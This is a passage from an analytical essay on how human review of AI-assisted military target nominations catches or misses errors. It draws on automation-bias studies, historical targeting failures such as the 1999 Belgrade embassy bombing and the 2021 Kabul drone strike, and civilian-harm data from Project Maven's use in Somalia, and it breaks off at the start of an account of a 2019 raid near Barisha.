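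Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked senior American officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges how much they would trust hypothetical AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, their trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. One officer wanted a system to be more than 95 per cent accurate before it could carry out strikes with no human to hold accountable.

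The officers were answering questions about hypothetical systems, so their answers don't show how well they would review a target. The answers do suggest that senior officers don't trust AI blindly. The officers also trust it more when a person stays involved, although the safety that person adds depends on how many errors he or she catches.

An army's reviewers can also catch few errors without being biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault. They think early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds per target were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. According to the officer known as B., the pressure for more targets also came from superiors. On either account, a more sceptical reviewer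 might have changed little, because the reviewers were doing what the army wanted.

### What a review step lets through

None of these experiments measured how many wrong nominations a real targeting staff catches, though the number of mistaken attacks depends heavily on it. In a hypothetical case, software nominates 1,000 buildings, 100 of them wrongly, and one person reviews them all. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors approves 20 mistaken attacks, while one who catches 20 per cent approves 80, yet both count as "a human in the loop".

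The reviewer may also reject sound nominations. If we apply the 45 per cent figure from the cadet experiment, despite its problems, the reviewer discards 405 of the 900 sound nominations and keeps 495.

| | Catches 80% of errors | Catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations approved | 20 | 80 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong, if the reviewer keeps all 900 sound ones | 2.2% | 8.2% |
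| Share of approvals that are wrong, if the reviewer discards 405 sound ones | 3.9% | 13.9% |

In the bottom right-hand corner, the approved list is less accurate than the software's list. The reviewer rejects 45 per cent of the correct nominations but only 20 per cent of the wrong ones, so the share of errors rises from 10 to almost 14 per cent.

A reviewer who wrongly rejects sound targets can cause more mistaken attacks if the army sets a quota. If the force simply attacks fewer places, the 405 lost targets might not matter to someone who cares only about civilians, since the review still removes some mistaken attacks and adds none. But suppose the commander wants 900 strikes and tells the staff to keep going until they have them. The careful reviewer approves only 515 of every 1,000 nominations, so the software has to produce about 1,750 to fill the list, and about 35 wrong targets get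 through instead of 20.

### Reliability, workload and training

People check a machine less carefully when it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is partly rational, because checking takes time and rarely finds an error when the system is reliable. But it means that improving the software can help much less than one would expect from its accuracy figures.

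In a hypothetical case, 100 of 1,000 target nominations are wrong and a reviewer catches 80 of them, so 20 errors get through. The developers then halve the error rate, leaving 50 errors, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20 per cent. Now 40 errors get through, twice as many as before. At that catch rate, the developers would have to cut the errors to 25 to get back to 20. A real reviewer might not relax nearly so much, but a test of the software alone could still show a clear improvement while the number of mistaken attacks went up.

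More nominations also mean more missed errors, even if reviewers stay equally careful. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If 10 per cent of nominations were wrong in both cases and reviewers caught 80 per cent of the errors, they would miss 2 wrong targets a year from the human process and 365 from the AI system. Shereshevsky's own concern is about lawful targets, so perfect review would not remove it. He and Yuval Shany argue that armies have often spared such targets partly because they couldn't find or attack them all, and that software weakens this restraint.

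Reviewers are also unlikely to stay equally careful throughout. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. If so, a staff that uses it on routine nominations will have less for the difficult ones. Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 80 hours in total, or just under five minutes for each of 1,000 nominations. If they gave 900 of the nominations two minutes each, they would have half an hour for each of the other 100. But that helps only if they can tell which 100 need the extra time, and optional vetting has the same weakness.

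Evidence on time pressure is limited. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the survey that supplied the cadets' comparison group, gave 9,000 adults the aircraft task. They were three or four percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined tighter time limits with pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. More time would have helped little when the picture hid the feature needed to answer correctly.

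People who were better at the task were less likely to change their answers after advice from an algorithm. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers in more than 25 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right. A reviewer who knows what a barracks looks like from above should likewise be less likely to accept an algorithm's mistake about one.

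Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI switched their answers 20 per cent of the time after an algorithm's advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare the higher rate in the middle group to the way beginners in many subjects overestimate what they know. The survey compared different people and didn't train anyone, and the switches included good corrections as well as bad ones, so it doesn't show that a short introductory course could do more harm than good.

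Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changed answers that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose with their background in AI from about half to nearly 70 per cent. At half, the changes fix as many mistakes as they create, so the advice brings no net benefit. The increase suggests that knowledge of AI can help people use advice selectively, which is more useful to a targeting staff than a general inclination to trust or distrust it.

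Changes in procedure may also help. Holbrook and colleagues cite research on planning healthy meals, in which techniques that made people think harder reduced overtrust in AI. They suggest requiring people to deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. A targeting staff could similarly have a reviewer study the imagery and write down what the building seems to be before seeing the software's label. However, Holbrook's own participants committed to an answer first and still usually deferred to the AI when it disagreed, so this is unlikely to work if the reviewer has little evidence.

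Staff could also give the reviewer the case against attacking the target. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 changed their answer, and the proportion was almost the same for both kinds of adviser. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again.

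The dilemma had no correct answer, so the cadets weren't catching errors. The second shift shows that a recommendation's influence needn't last once people hear the opposite one, but many cadets may simply have followed whatever they read last. If so, a reviewer who reads the case for "clinic" after the case for "barracks" might reject sound targets as readily as wrong ones.

### Reviewers who share the machine's data

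All of these remedies assume that someone who looks carefully enough can see the error. That holds in an example from Wood and Rebera, where software flags an unarmed person as a threat and a human reviews the footage, sees no weapon, and stops the process. The reviewer can catch this error because the footage shows whether the person is armed.

Suppose that soldiers left the two-storey block last year and a clinic moved in, but the database still lists the block as a barracks. The software nominates it as a target on that basis. A diligent reviewer confirms that the address and coordinates match the record, and approves the target. Neither the software's processing nor the reviewer's check was faulty, but both relied on an out-of-date record.

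Reading the old record again provides no new information about the building. If 90 per cent of the blocks with such a record are still barracks, the chance stays at 90 per cent after the reviewer checks the file, because the reviewer will find "barracks" there whether or not the soldiers have left. A recent photograph does provide new information. Suppose such photographs show military activity at 90 per cent of the blocks that are still barracks and at 20 per cent of those that aren't. By Bayes' theorem, a photograph with military activity raises the chance to almost 98 per cent, and one without it lowers the chance to 53 per cent, at which few commanders would knowingly bomb the building.

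Suppose that stale data caused 60 of the 100 errors in the 1,000 nominations, and that the other 40 are mistakes visible in the file, such as delivery vans labelled as military trucks. The table assumes that nobody can detect a stale record from the file alone.

| Kind of review | Stale-data errors caught | Other errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who catches 80% of visible mistakes | 0 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 68 |
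| A second, equally good reviewer with the same file | 0 of 60 | 38 of 40 | 62 |
| A perfect reviewer with the same file | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60 |
| One ordinary reviewer with new information that exposes half the stale records | 30 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 38 |

An ordinary reviewer with fresh information does much better than a perfect reviewer without it. Hiring more reviewers, giving them more time or training them to resist automation bias can't bring the number below 60, because none of these measures would reveal that the soldiers have moved out.

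A file may contain hints of an error. For example, a reviewer might notice that the newest report is 14 months old and treat that as a reason for doubt. This is probably the easiest check available, but the screen may not make the reports' ages obvious.

A review can even make things worse if it relies on the same data the software used, because it adds confidence without adding evidence. In Holbrook's experiments, participants became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, although it agreed at random. If software proposes a target and two officers confirm it from the same old report, a commander may likewise feel much surer than that one report justifies.

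People can also learn to make a machine's errors themselves. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people classified items with the help of a biased AI. In one experiment, participants kept making the AI's errors after the researchers removed it. If the same happens to targeting staff, reviewers who have worked with a system for months may be bad at spotting its typical errors, even when they have fresh imagery.

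Independent evidence means information that could have contradicted the nomination: a new drone pass, a call to an aid agency, or a source who has been inside the building since the last report. Obtaining it for 1,000 buildings would take far longer than reading 1,000 files, and some of it may be impossible to get in a war. The legal article *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* argues that precautions to verify targets must apply at all stages, and that some can fall outside the human operator's role. For example, software could hold back any entry that rests on a single old source until someone obtains a newer one. A reviewer at the end of the process is much less likely to stop an error caused by outdated information, especially with only the original file and a few minutes per target.

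## Intelligence failures in targeting before AI

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring at least 20 other people. The planners thought the building was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which helped equip the Yugoslav military. Several groups of human reviewers had checked the target before the bomber took off, and none caught the mistake.

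Thomas Pickering, the American diplomat who went to Beijing that June to explain the bombing, gave the main official account. In *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), he blames a bad method for locating the directorate, databases that put the embassy in the wrong place, and reviews that caught neither problem.

### How the CIA found the wrong building

CIA officers began considering the directorate as a target in March 1999. It was the only target the agency selected in the 78-day campaign, according to Dumbaugh's (2000) report for Congress, *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*. A New York Times investigation, summarised by the media watchdog FAIR, traced the proposal to the CIA's Counter-Proliferation Division, a small office that tracked the spread of missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The office had no experience of choosing bombing targets, and apparently nobody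 had asked it to propose one.

The office had the directorate's correct street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti in New Belgrade. But a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates, and none of the three maps the CIA consulted marked the directorate. The newest, an American government map from 1997, showed an unidentified building where the embassy stood.

An intelligence officer in Washington therefore estimated the position. The officer found three buildings with known addresses on the map: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer drew parallel lines from them to the boulevard and assumed that it had the same street numbers where the lines crossed it. This method works only if parallel streets follow the same numbering sequence, with odd and even numbers on the same sides, and some of these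 assumptions were wrong in New Belgrade.

Soldiers use such techniques to get a rough position in the field. Here they gave the location of the embassy, which Pickering said was about 300 metres from the directorate.

Three days after the bombing, reporters asked whether the target had rested on a single source. In the US Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999), a senior intelligence official said it had not, and later explained that several sources had supplied the street address. That was true, but those sources supported only the address, not the step from the address to a particular building. A false match in intelligence fusion can mislead analysts in the same way.

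The proposal also looked more finished than it was. According to the New York Times, the analyst downloaded a targeting form from a secure Pentagon computer, filled it in and sent it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The form gave reviewers a location but did not indicate how he had determined it.

Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre considered the larger failure to be that the target folder did not describe how the target had been located. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999) told a House committee that senior officers would have questioned the location if the folder had described the method. The rest of his testimony gives some reason to doubt this, since he also said that approvers normally did not question how a target was located.

 

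### Why the databases did not show the embassy

Staff checked the coordinates against several databases for protected sites nearby. China had moved its embassy from Old Belgrade to New Belgrade in 1996, but every database the staff used still listed the old address, so the check found no embassy at or near the target.

The right address was in the phone book and on the diplomatic list, and American officials had visited the building. Investigators also found a 1997 intelligence report that gave the new address, but nobody had entered that address in the databases. Pickering explains that the staff who maintained the databases gave priority to military targets, because those could threaten American forces, and paid much less attention to places that the air force should avoid.

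Checking the no-strike list could still have revealed the error if someone had compiled the list separately. But the list and the target databases shared information, so both contained the embassy's outdated address. Comparing them could reveal a typing error, but not that the embassy had moved.

The false location misled people even after the attack. One official at the Pentagon briefing recalled that when he heard the embassy had been hit, he assumed the bombs had been meant for the defence ministry in Old Belgrade, the target nearest the embassy's old address.

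### What the reviewers checked

After the CIA proposed the target, military staffs in Europe and at the Pentagon reviewed it. They asked whether the directorate was worth bombing, how best to attack it and what else the bombs might damage. These were sensible questions, but the answers depended little on where the directorate was, so they were unlikely to reveal a mistake about its location.

The US European Command checked the coordinates only by comparing the target sheet with what mapping analysts had put in the database. A match showed only that people had copied the coordinates correctly, and Pickering calls the process circular.

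Imagery gave the reviewers a more independent source, but officials later disagreed about what it could have shown. Those at the May briefing said that the building looked like a plausible headquarters and had no feature that marked it as an embassy. A senior intelligence official told the New York Times that any imagery expert should have seen that it looked nothing like a warehouse or a Serbian government building. Both were speaking with hindsight. The imagery analysts were looking at a building labelled as a headquarters, and a fenced office building could be either a headquarters or an embassy.

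The target's label may have changed as the proposal moved between offices. France's chief of defence staff, General Jean-Pierre Kelche, said he had not objected because he had been told that the target was an arms storage facility. If he believed that, he had even less reason to suspect that there were diplomats in the building.

Extra readers did not help much either. Analysts on the CIA's Balkan task force followed an electronic discussion of the target without taking part. They explained in the CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999) that they had no knowledge that would have let them correct the mistake. Officials who had been to the embassy, and others who had such knowledge, never saw the proposal. The Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* (2001) reports that a CIA officer who later sued the agency argued that his boss could have prevented the bombing by checking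 with sources who knew Belgrade. The officer had an interest in shifting the blame, but Pickering's account supports him on this point.

### The officer who doubted the target

One intelligence officer suspected the building was the wrong one. He had no authority to review targets, but eight days before the attack he called an official at the mapping agency and said he had heard the directorate was about 1,000 yards further south. The official tried and failed to arrange a meeting between the officer and the analyst who had proposed the target.

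A few days later the mapping agency sent the officer six more images, which convinced him that he was right. He raised the matter with military officers in Naples and was still checking when the bombs fell. The officers in Naples said later that he had not made his questions sound serious enough to take the target off the list.

The CIA's disciplinary board asked further questions about these missed chances, including why someone who heard on the day of the bombing that the agency might have the wrong building did not tell his supervisor. The questions appear in the CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), but the released copy redacts most of the names and contains no answers.

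The officer's doubts failed to stop the bombing partly because of missed calls, which can happen in any organisation. But the procedure made those missed calls much more harmful than they needed to be. The target stayed on the list unless somebody with enough authority removed it, so only the officer who doubted the location had to persuade anyone. He also suspected only that the bombs would hit the wrong building. If he had known it was an embassy, a single call would probably have been enough.

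The CIA dismissed one employee and punished six others, including four managers. A lawyer for one of those reprimanded told Voice of America that the agency was blaming individuals for a systemic fault (Swan, 2000, *CIA-Embassy*). CIA Director George Tenet praised an official who had raised concerns early, according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*.

### Whether the bombing was a mistake at all

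The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is evidence of analytical error only if it was unintentional. China rejected the American explanation that it was a mistake. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) argues that the embassy had unmistakable symbols, that it looked completely different from the building the United States said it meant to hit, and that so many people could hardly all have neglected their duties. The Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken also quoted unnamed NATO sources who said the embassy was attacked deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav army radio signals.

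The New York Times interviewed more than 30 officials and found no evidence of this. Salon (2000) reported that William Arkin, a former army intelligence officer who strongly criticised NATO's bombing campaign, concluded that the strike was a mistake. A mistake seems much more likely, because the official account is detailed, embarrassing to those who gave it, and consistent with the CIA's internal papers.

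Still, most of the evidence comes from American officials. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the ICTY, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, accepted the American explanation and recommended against an investigation. But the committee relied mainly on public documents and quoted Pickering at length, so its report adds little independent confirmation.

### Kabul, August 2021

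In Belgrade the error was in a file for weeks. In Kabul it developed over a single day, while American drones watched the target.

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport. Three days later an American drone destroyed a white Toyota Corolla that its operators believed was carrying explosives for another attack. The driver was Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker. The strike killed as many as ten civilians, up to seven of them children.

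General Kenneth McKenzie described the day's events in a press briefing, transcribed in US Central Command's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his staff received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, several of which mentioned a white Corolla. Other intelligence pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners were using. As many as six drones were watching the area when a white Corolla arrived there at 8:52 a.m.

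The strike cell, the team that controlled the drones, followed the car for eight hours:

- The men in the car collected a bag at the compound, then picked up another man with a bag.
- They stopped at a building that the military later learned housed an aid organisation, and unloaded bags and jugs.
- At about the same time, an intelligence report said that an ISIS-K leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies.
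- In the afternoon, men loaded the boot with items that the cell took to be explosives.
- At 4:51 the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and a man walked up to it. The cell took him for a co-conspirator and fired two minutes later.

The intelligence about the compound was good. McKenzie said that ISIS-K fired rockets from there the next day. The mistake was to connect the plot with this car. White Corollas are very common in Kabul, and aid workers also collect colleagues and move supplies, so most of what the cell saw was about as likely if Ahmadi was innocent as if he was an attacker. Eight hours of such observations should have changed the odds only a little, but the cell became more confident, much like the Army analysts in the anchoring experiments, whose early judgements became firmer.

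Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and attributed it to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). He found that the interpretation of the intelligence was flawed (Roque, *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*). The full report is classified, so it is hard to judge how much each factor contributed. Said found no violation of law, and nobody was punished, a result that Human Rights Watch (2021) called deeply troubling.

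McKenzie told reporters that this "was not a rushed strike", but also that the threat had left no time to study the pattern of life around the target. Both statements can be true, because the cell had eight hours to watch the car but very little time to find out who was driving it. Identifying the tenant of the building where the men unloaded the jugs might have been the most useful check of the day, and it required a source other than video.

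The cell's last chance to save the children came in the courtyard, where it reported seeing only two men. After reports of civilian deaths, staff reviewed the same footage and found a few partly hidden figures moving in the compound. The Kabul strike therefore also involved a failure at the engagement stage. If someone had noticed those figures, the cell might have held its fire even though it was still wrong about Ahmadi.

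The misreading continued after the strike, when the cell reported a second explosion that seemed to confirm the car had carried a bomb. Investigators later decided that a propane tank had most likely caused the explosion. Central Command acknowledged possible civilian casualties within about six hours, but military leaders kept defending the strike until journalists' work on the ground and an investigation of more than two weeks changed the official view.

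### The case for war in Iraq

The best-known intelligence failure of this period concerned a country's weapons programmes rather than a single target. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March and found no such stockpiles. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons.

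Some of the errors about Iraq resemble those in Belgrade. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories relied heavily on one Iraqi defector, known as Curveball, whose story reached American analysts through German intelligence. Later assessments built on earlier ones, so repetition could be mistaken for supporting evidence. Analysts also took missing evidence as proof that Iraq was good at hiding things.

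But deciding to go to war differs from choosing a building to bomb. Political leaders had their own reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein, and might have invaded on a weaker assessment. They were already considering war when they asked for the analysis, so their views could have influenced it as well as the reverse. The commission found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions, though it thought the atmosphere had discouraged scepticism. There was also time for an outside check, and United Nations inspectors spent almost four months in Iraq before the invasion without finding the weapons. Although Iraq is good evidence that flawed analysis can survive at the highest level of government, we can infer little from it about how a commander treats a target list.

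### Errors during the attack

In other disasters, the analysis was sound and the people carrying out the attack made the errors. These cases count against the claim that the decisive errors happen during analysis.

In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The American military's investigation found that the intended target was a different building, which the Taliban had seized. Unlike in Belgrade, the crew had the target's correct coordinates and the no-strike list included the building that was hit.

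The crew had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing or the no-strike list loaded on the aircraft. After the gunship moved away to avoid a possible missile, the crew entered the coordinates, and the sensors pointed to an empty field. The crew looked nearby for a large building that matched a verbal description and chose the hospital. When the aircraft returned closer to its original position, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the description instead.

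About a minute before firing, the crew sent its headquarters the coordinates of the building it was actually aiming at, which was the hospital. Staff there had a good no-strike list, but nobody checked the coordinates against it. About ten minutes into the attack, the charity phoned to say that its hospital was under fire, but the gunship finished firing before commanders understood what had happened.

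Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, attributes both the Kunduz and Kabul strikes to confirmation bias. That seems right, and it means the bias can affect gunship crews as well as analysts. A crew can become attached to a first identification in a few minutes.

The air war over Yugoslavia included a deadlier mistake of this kind than the embassy bombing. On 14 April 1999, NATO pilots near Djakovica in Kosovo attacked convoys that contained civilian vehicles. According to a Yugoslav government publication, 73 people died. The pilots had seen villages burning and concluded that the vehicles belonged to the forces setting the fires. They were flying at about 15,000 feet. According to NATO, the vehicles looked military to the naked eye but looked like tractors on the cockpit video. The ICTY committee noted that in most of the aircraft, one person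 had to both fly the plane and identify the target.

In that case, a check during the attack eventually worked. Someone questioned whether Serb forces would travel in a convoy of that size, and about twenty minutes later an order suspended the attacks until the target could be verified. NATO's bomber crew over Belgrade had no such opportunity to catch the error, because nothing visible at night from that height would have shown that the building was an embassy.

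### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The missile launch came about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

Recent accounts differ on what the ship's Aegis combat system did. Crootof writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with the icon of a fighter and that the crew deferred to the machine despite contrary data, which would make the disaster an example of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output, which would make it an example of algorithm aversion.

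The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with the data the ship had recorded. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards them. One had also linked it to a code associated with Iranian F-14s, but that code probably came from another aircraft at the airport.

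The inquiry clearly supports Kahn and colleagues on the quality of the data. It supports them less well on the identification, because correct altitude and transponder readings did not by themselves identify the aircraft as an airliner. People in the ship's control room had to interpret the readings, and they reached the wrong conclusion. If a fighter symbol then appeared on the displays, it may well have reflected what the crew had entered. An officer who believed the symbol would have been trusting a colleague's mistake on a screen, which does not fit neatly under either kind of bias.

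The displays probably made matters worse, because the large screens did not show the aircraft's altitude and the captain depended on what others read from smaller ones. Earlier intelligence also mattered a little, since the crew knew that Iran had moved F-14s to the airport. But that intelligence was correct, and the fatal misreading happened on the ship.

### The cases compared

| Case | Stage where the error entered | Last missed check | Would a ban on autonomous weapons have applied? |
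|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | Analysis: the CIA converted an address into the wrong location | An officer's doubts never reached senior commanders | No. People chose the building and a crew bombed it |
| Kabul, 2021 | Analysis, during a live operation: the strike cell linked the wrong car to a plot | Nobody noticed the figures in the courtyard | No. People chose the car and ordered the strike |
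| Iraq, 2002–03 | Analysis: agencies misjudged a country's weapons | Leaders did not wait for the inspectors to finish | No. The decision was whether to go to war |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Engagement: the crew aimed at the wrong building | Headquarters did not match the coordinates to the no-strike list | No. The crew chose the building |
| Djakovica, 1999 | Engagement: pilots misidentified vehicles | Pilots did not take a closer look before bombing | No. Pilots chose the vehicles |
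| Vincennes, 1988 | Engagement: the crew misread or misreported correct data | Nobody confirmed the aircraft's altitude before launch | No. The captain ordered the launch |

A ban would not have applied to any of these attacks, because people chose the target every time. This supports the argument less than it appears to, since the ban would not have applied regardless of where the error occurred. The table also leaves out failures of highly automated weapons, such as the Patriot missile incidents of 2003, where a rule about the engagement stage is much more relevant.

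We also cannot tell from famous failures how often errors begin in the analysis. The Belgrade bombing became famous because the building was an embassy. If the CIA had directed the same bombs at an ordinary office block, the mistake might have received a few lines in a report or never become known outside Belgrade.

Hamre gave figures for the whole air war. NATO attacked over 900 targets and caused unintended damage on 30 occasions. In ten of these, the bombs hit the intended target but also killed civilians. In three, people identified the wrong target, and two were mechanical failures. Investigators had not yet found the cause of 14. The last was the embassy bombing, which Hamre called the only misidentification in target development. By his count, one of the 16 explained cases was an analysis-stage error of this kind.

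This is evidence against the premise that grave errors often begin in the analysis, but the count includes only damage that NATO recognised as unintended. If analysts had wrongly described a civilian factory as an arms plant, and the bombs had destroyed it as planned, NATO would probably have counted the attack as a success. Errors during an attack are easier to discover because the bombs land somewhere other than the planned location or hit people nobody expected to be there.

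Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. The figure does not show how many of these errors began in intelligence analysis. It includes both analysts who attach the wrong name to a phone and pilots who mistake a tractor for a troop carrier.

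## Strikes prepared with AI-assisted analysis: Somalia and Minab

The strike cell that killed Zamarai Ahmadi in Kabul worked without Project Maven. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, quotes a Maven team member who wrote on LinkedIn that the ten civilians killed would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Software that detected the half-hidden figures in the courtyard might have prevented the strike. But the military had been using Maven elsewhere since December 2017, and the results there give some idea of whether it made strikes safer.

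### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, and the news site The Intercept published a study of American strikes in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before Maven's algorithms arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017 with the two years after. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last is derived from them.

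| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim it does. He does not say that Maven caused the rise. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and he considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

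Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, the 153 strikes after December 2017 would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

The higher toll per strike could easily be chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk to civilians in each strike had stayed the same, a gap of this size would still appear roughly a quarter of the time. The sample is also too small to rule out a modest improvement. Detecting a fall from 14 to 10 per cent in the share of strikes that harm civilians would require about a thousand strikes in each period. The study therefore offers no support for Maven's advocates and only weak evidence that targeting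 became less accurate.

The rules for strikes also changed. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that for most of the Obama years, American forces could attack suspected members of the armed group Al Shabab only if they judged them a threat to the United States. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of the country an area of "active hostilities", which let the military kill anyone it deemed a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. Shabibi adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and that the military used private contractors more. One would expect these changes to produce more strikes with or without AI.

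The directive came in March, so the looser rules already applied for about nine months of the "before" period. That was less than half of the period, whereas the rules covered all of the later one, so they could still explain much of the difference.

They may explain the number of strikes better than the toll of each one. Informed Comment (2018) reports that General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded American forces in Africa, said in April 2017 that he would keep the Obama-era requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. If his staff kept to it, the standard of care in each strike should not have fallen much.

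Another difficulty is that having Maven available did not mean the military used it. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the first algorithms judged each frame of video separately, so the marks around objects flickered on and off. They also marked far too much, and the analysts soon stopped using them. Kraus quotes Manson's verdict that the software "may as well have been in a closet". The project then sent someone who worked alongside the analysts, persuaded them to try it again and helped adjust it. For example, they considered whether to mark a person with an open box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

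The study counts all the time when the software was disconnected as "after Maven," even though the software could not have caused or prevented deaths then.

When people did use it, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, says the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain and at times less than 10 per cent. Somalia was less new to the models than most places, since the developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from there. The software also had successes. During one live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

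One strike from the later period shows that civilians could die for reasons with no obvious connection to software. In 2018 a missile near El Buur killed a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter, whom the military at first counted among five "terrorists". The military's own review, described by 1619 Education, found that the analysts felt pressure to get the strike done quickly and disagreed about who was in the vehicle, and even about how many passengers there were.

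The counts are uncertain. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars had identified 61 events since 2007 in which American action had allegedly harmed civilians. For 31 of these, either the military had confirmed the event or Airwars had rated it "fair", which requires at least two credible sources. The 2026 study has about 40 such events in four years, so unless Airwars has since upgraded many of them, some must rest on weaker reports. More recently, Common Dreams gave Airwars' minimum for the entire period since 2007 as 92 deaths, fewer than the 104 in the study's two periods combined. The study probably includes claims that Airwars' minimum leaves out.

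According to a critique in Hiiraan Online, Airwars sometimes attributes a strike to the United States when the only report mentions "international partners", although other foreign forces also fight in Somalia. This would distort the comparison only if doubtful reports were more common in one period than in the other. That is possible, because people may look harder for civilian deaths once a bombing campaign is in the news.

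Maven's goals included finding more targets and speeding up the targeting cycle, and Shabibi considers the rise in strikes consistent with them. If AI had found the targets for the 89 extra strikes, it would have contributed to about 35 deaths even if it was no less accurate than people. But the operators had unplugged the system, and it was mostly wrong when they plugged it back in, so it is unlikely to have found most of those targets. The change in the rules seems a much better explanation for the rise.

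Somalia could have been a proper trial of the algorithms if the military had recorded which strikes used them and compared those strikes with the others under the same rules. But Manson says the people who ran the project chose Somalia partly because a failure "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers".

### The car at Barisha

A single strike is sometimes more informative than two years of totals, if someone knows what the software contributed. One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was pointed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends.

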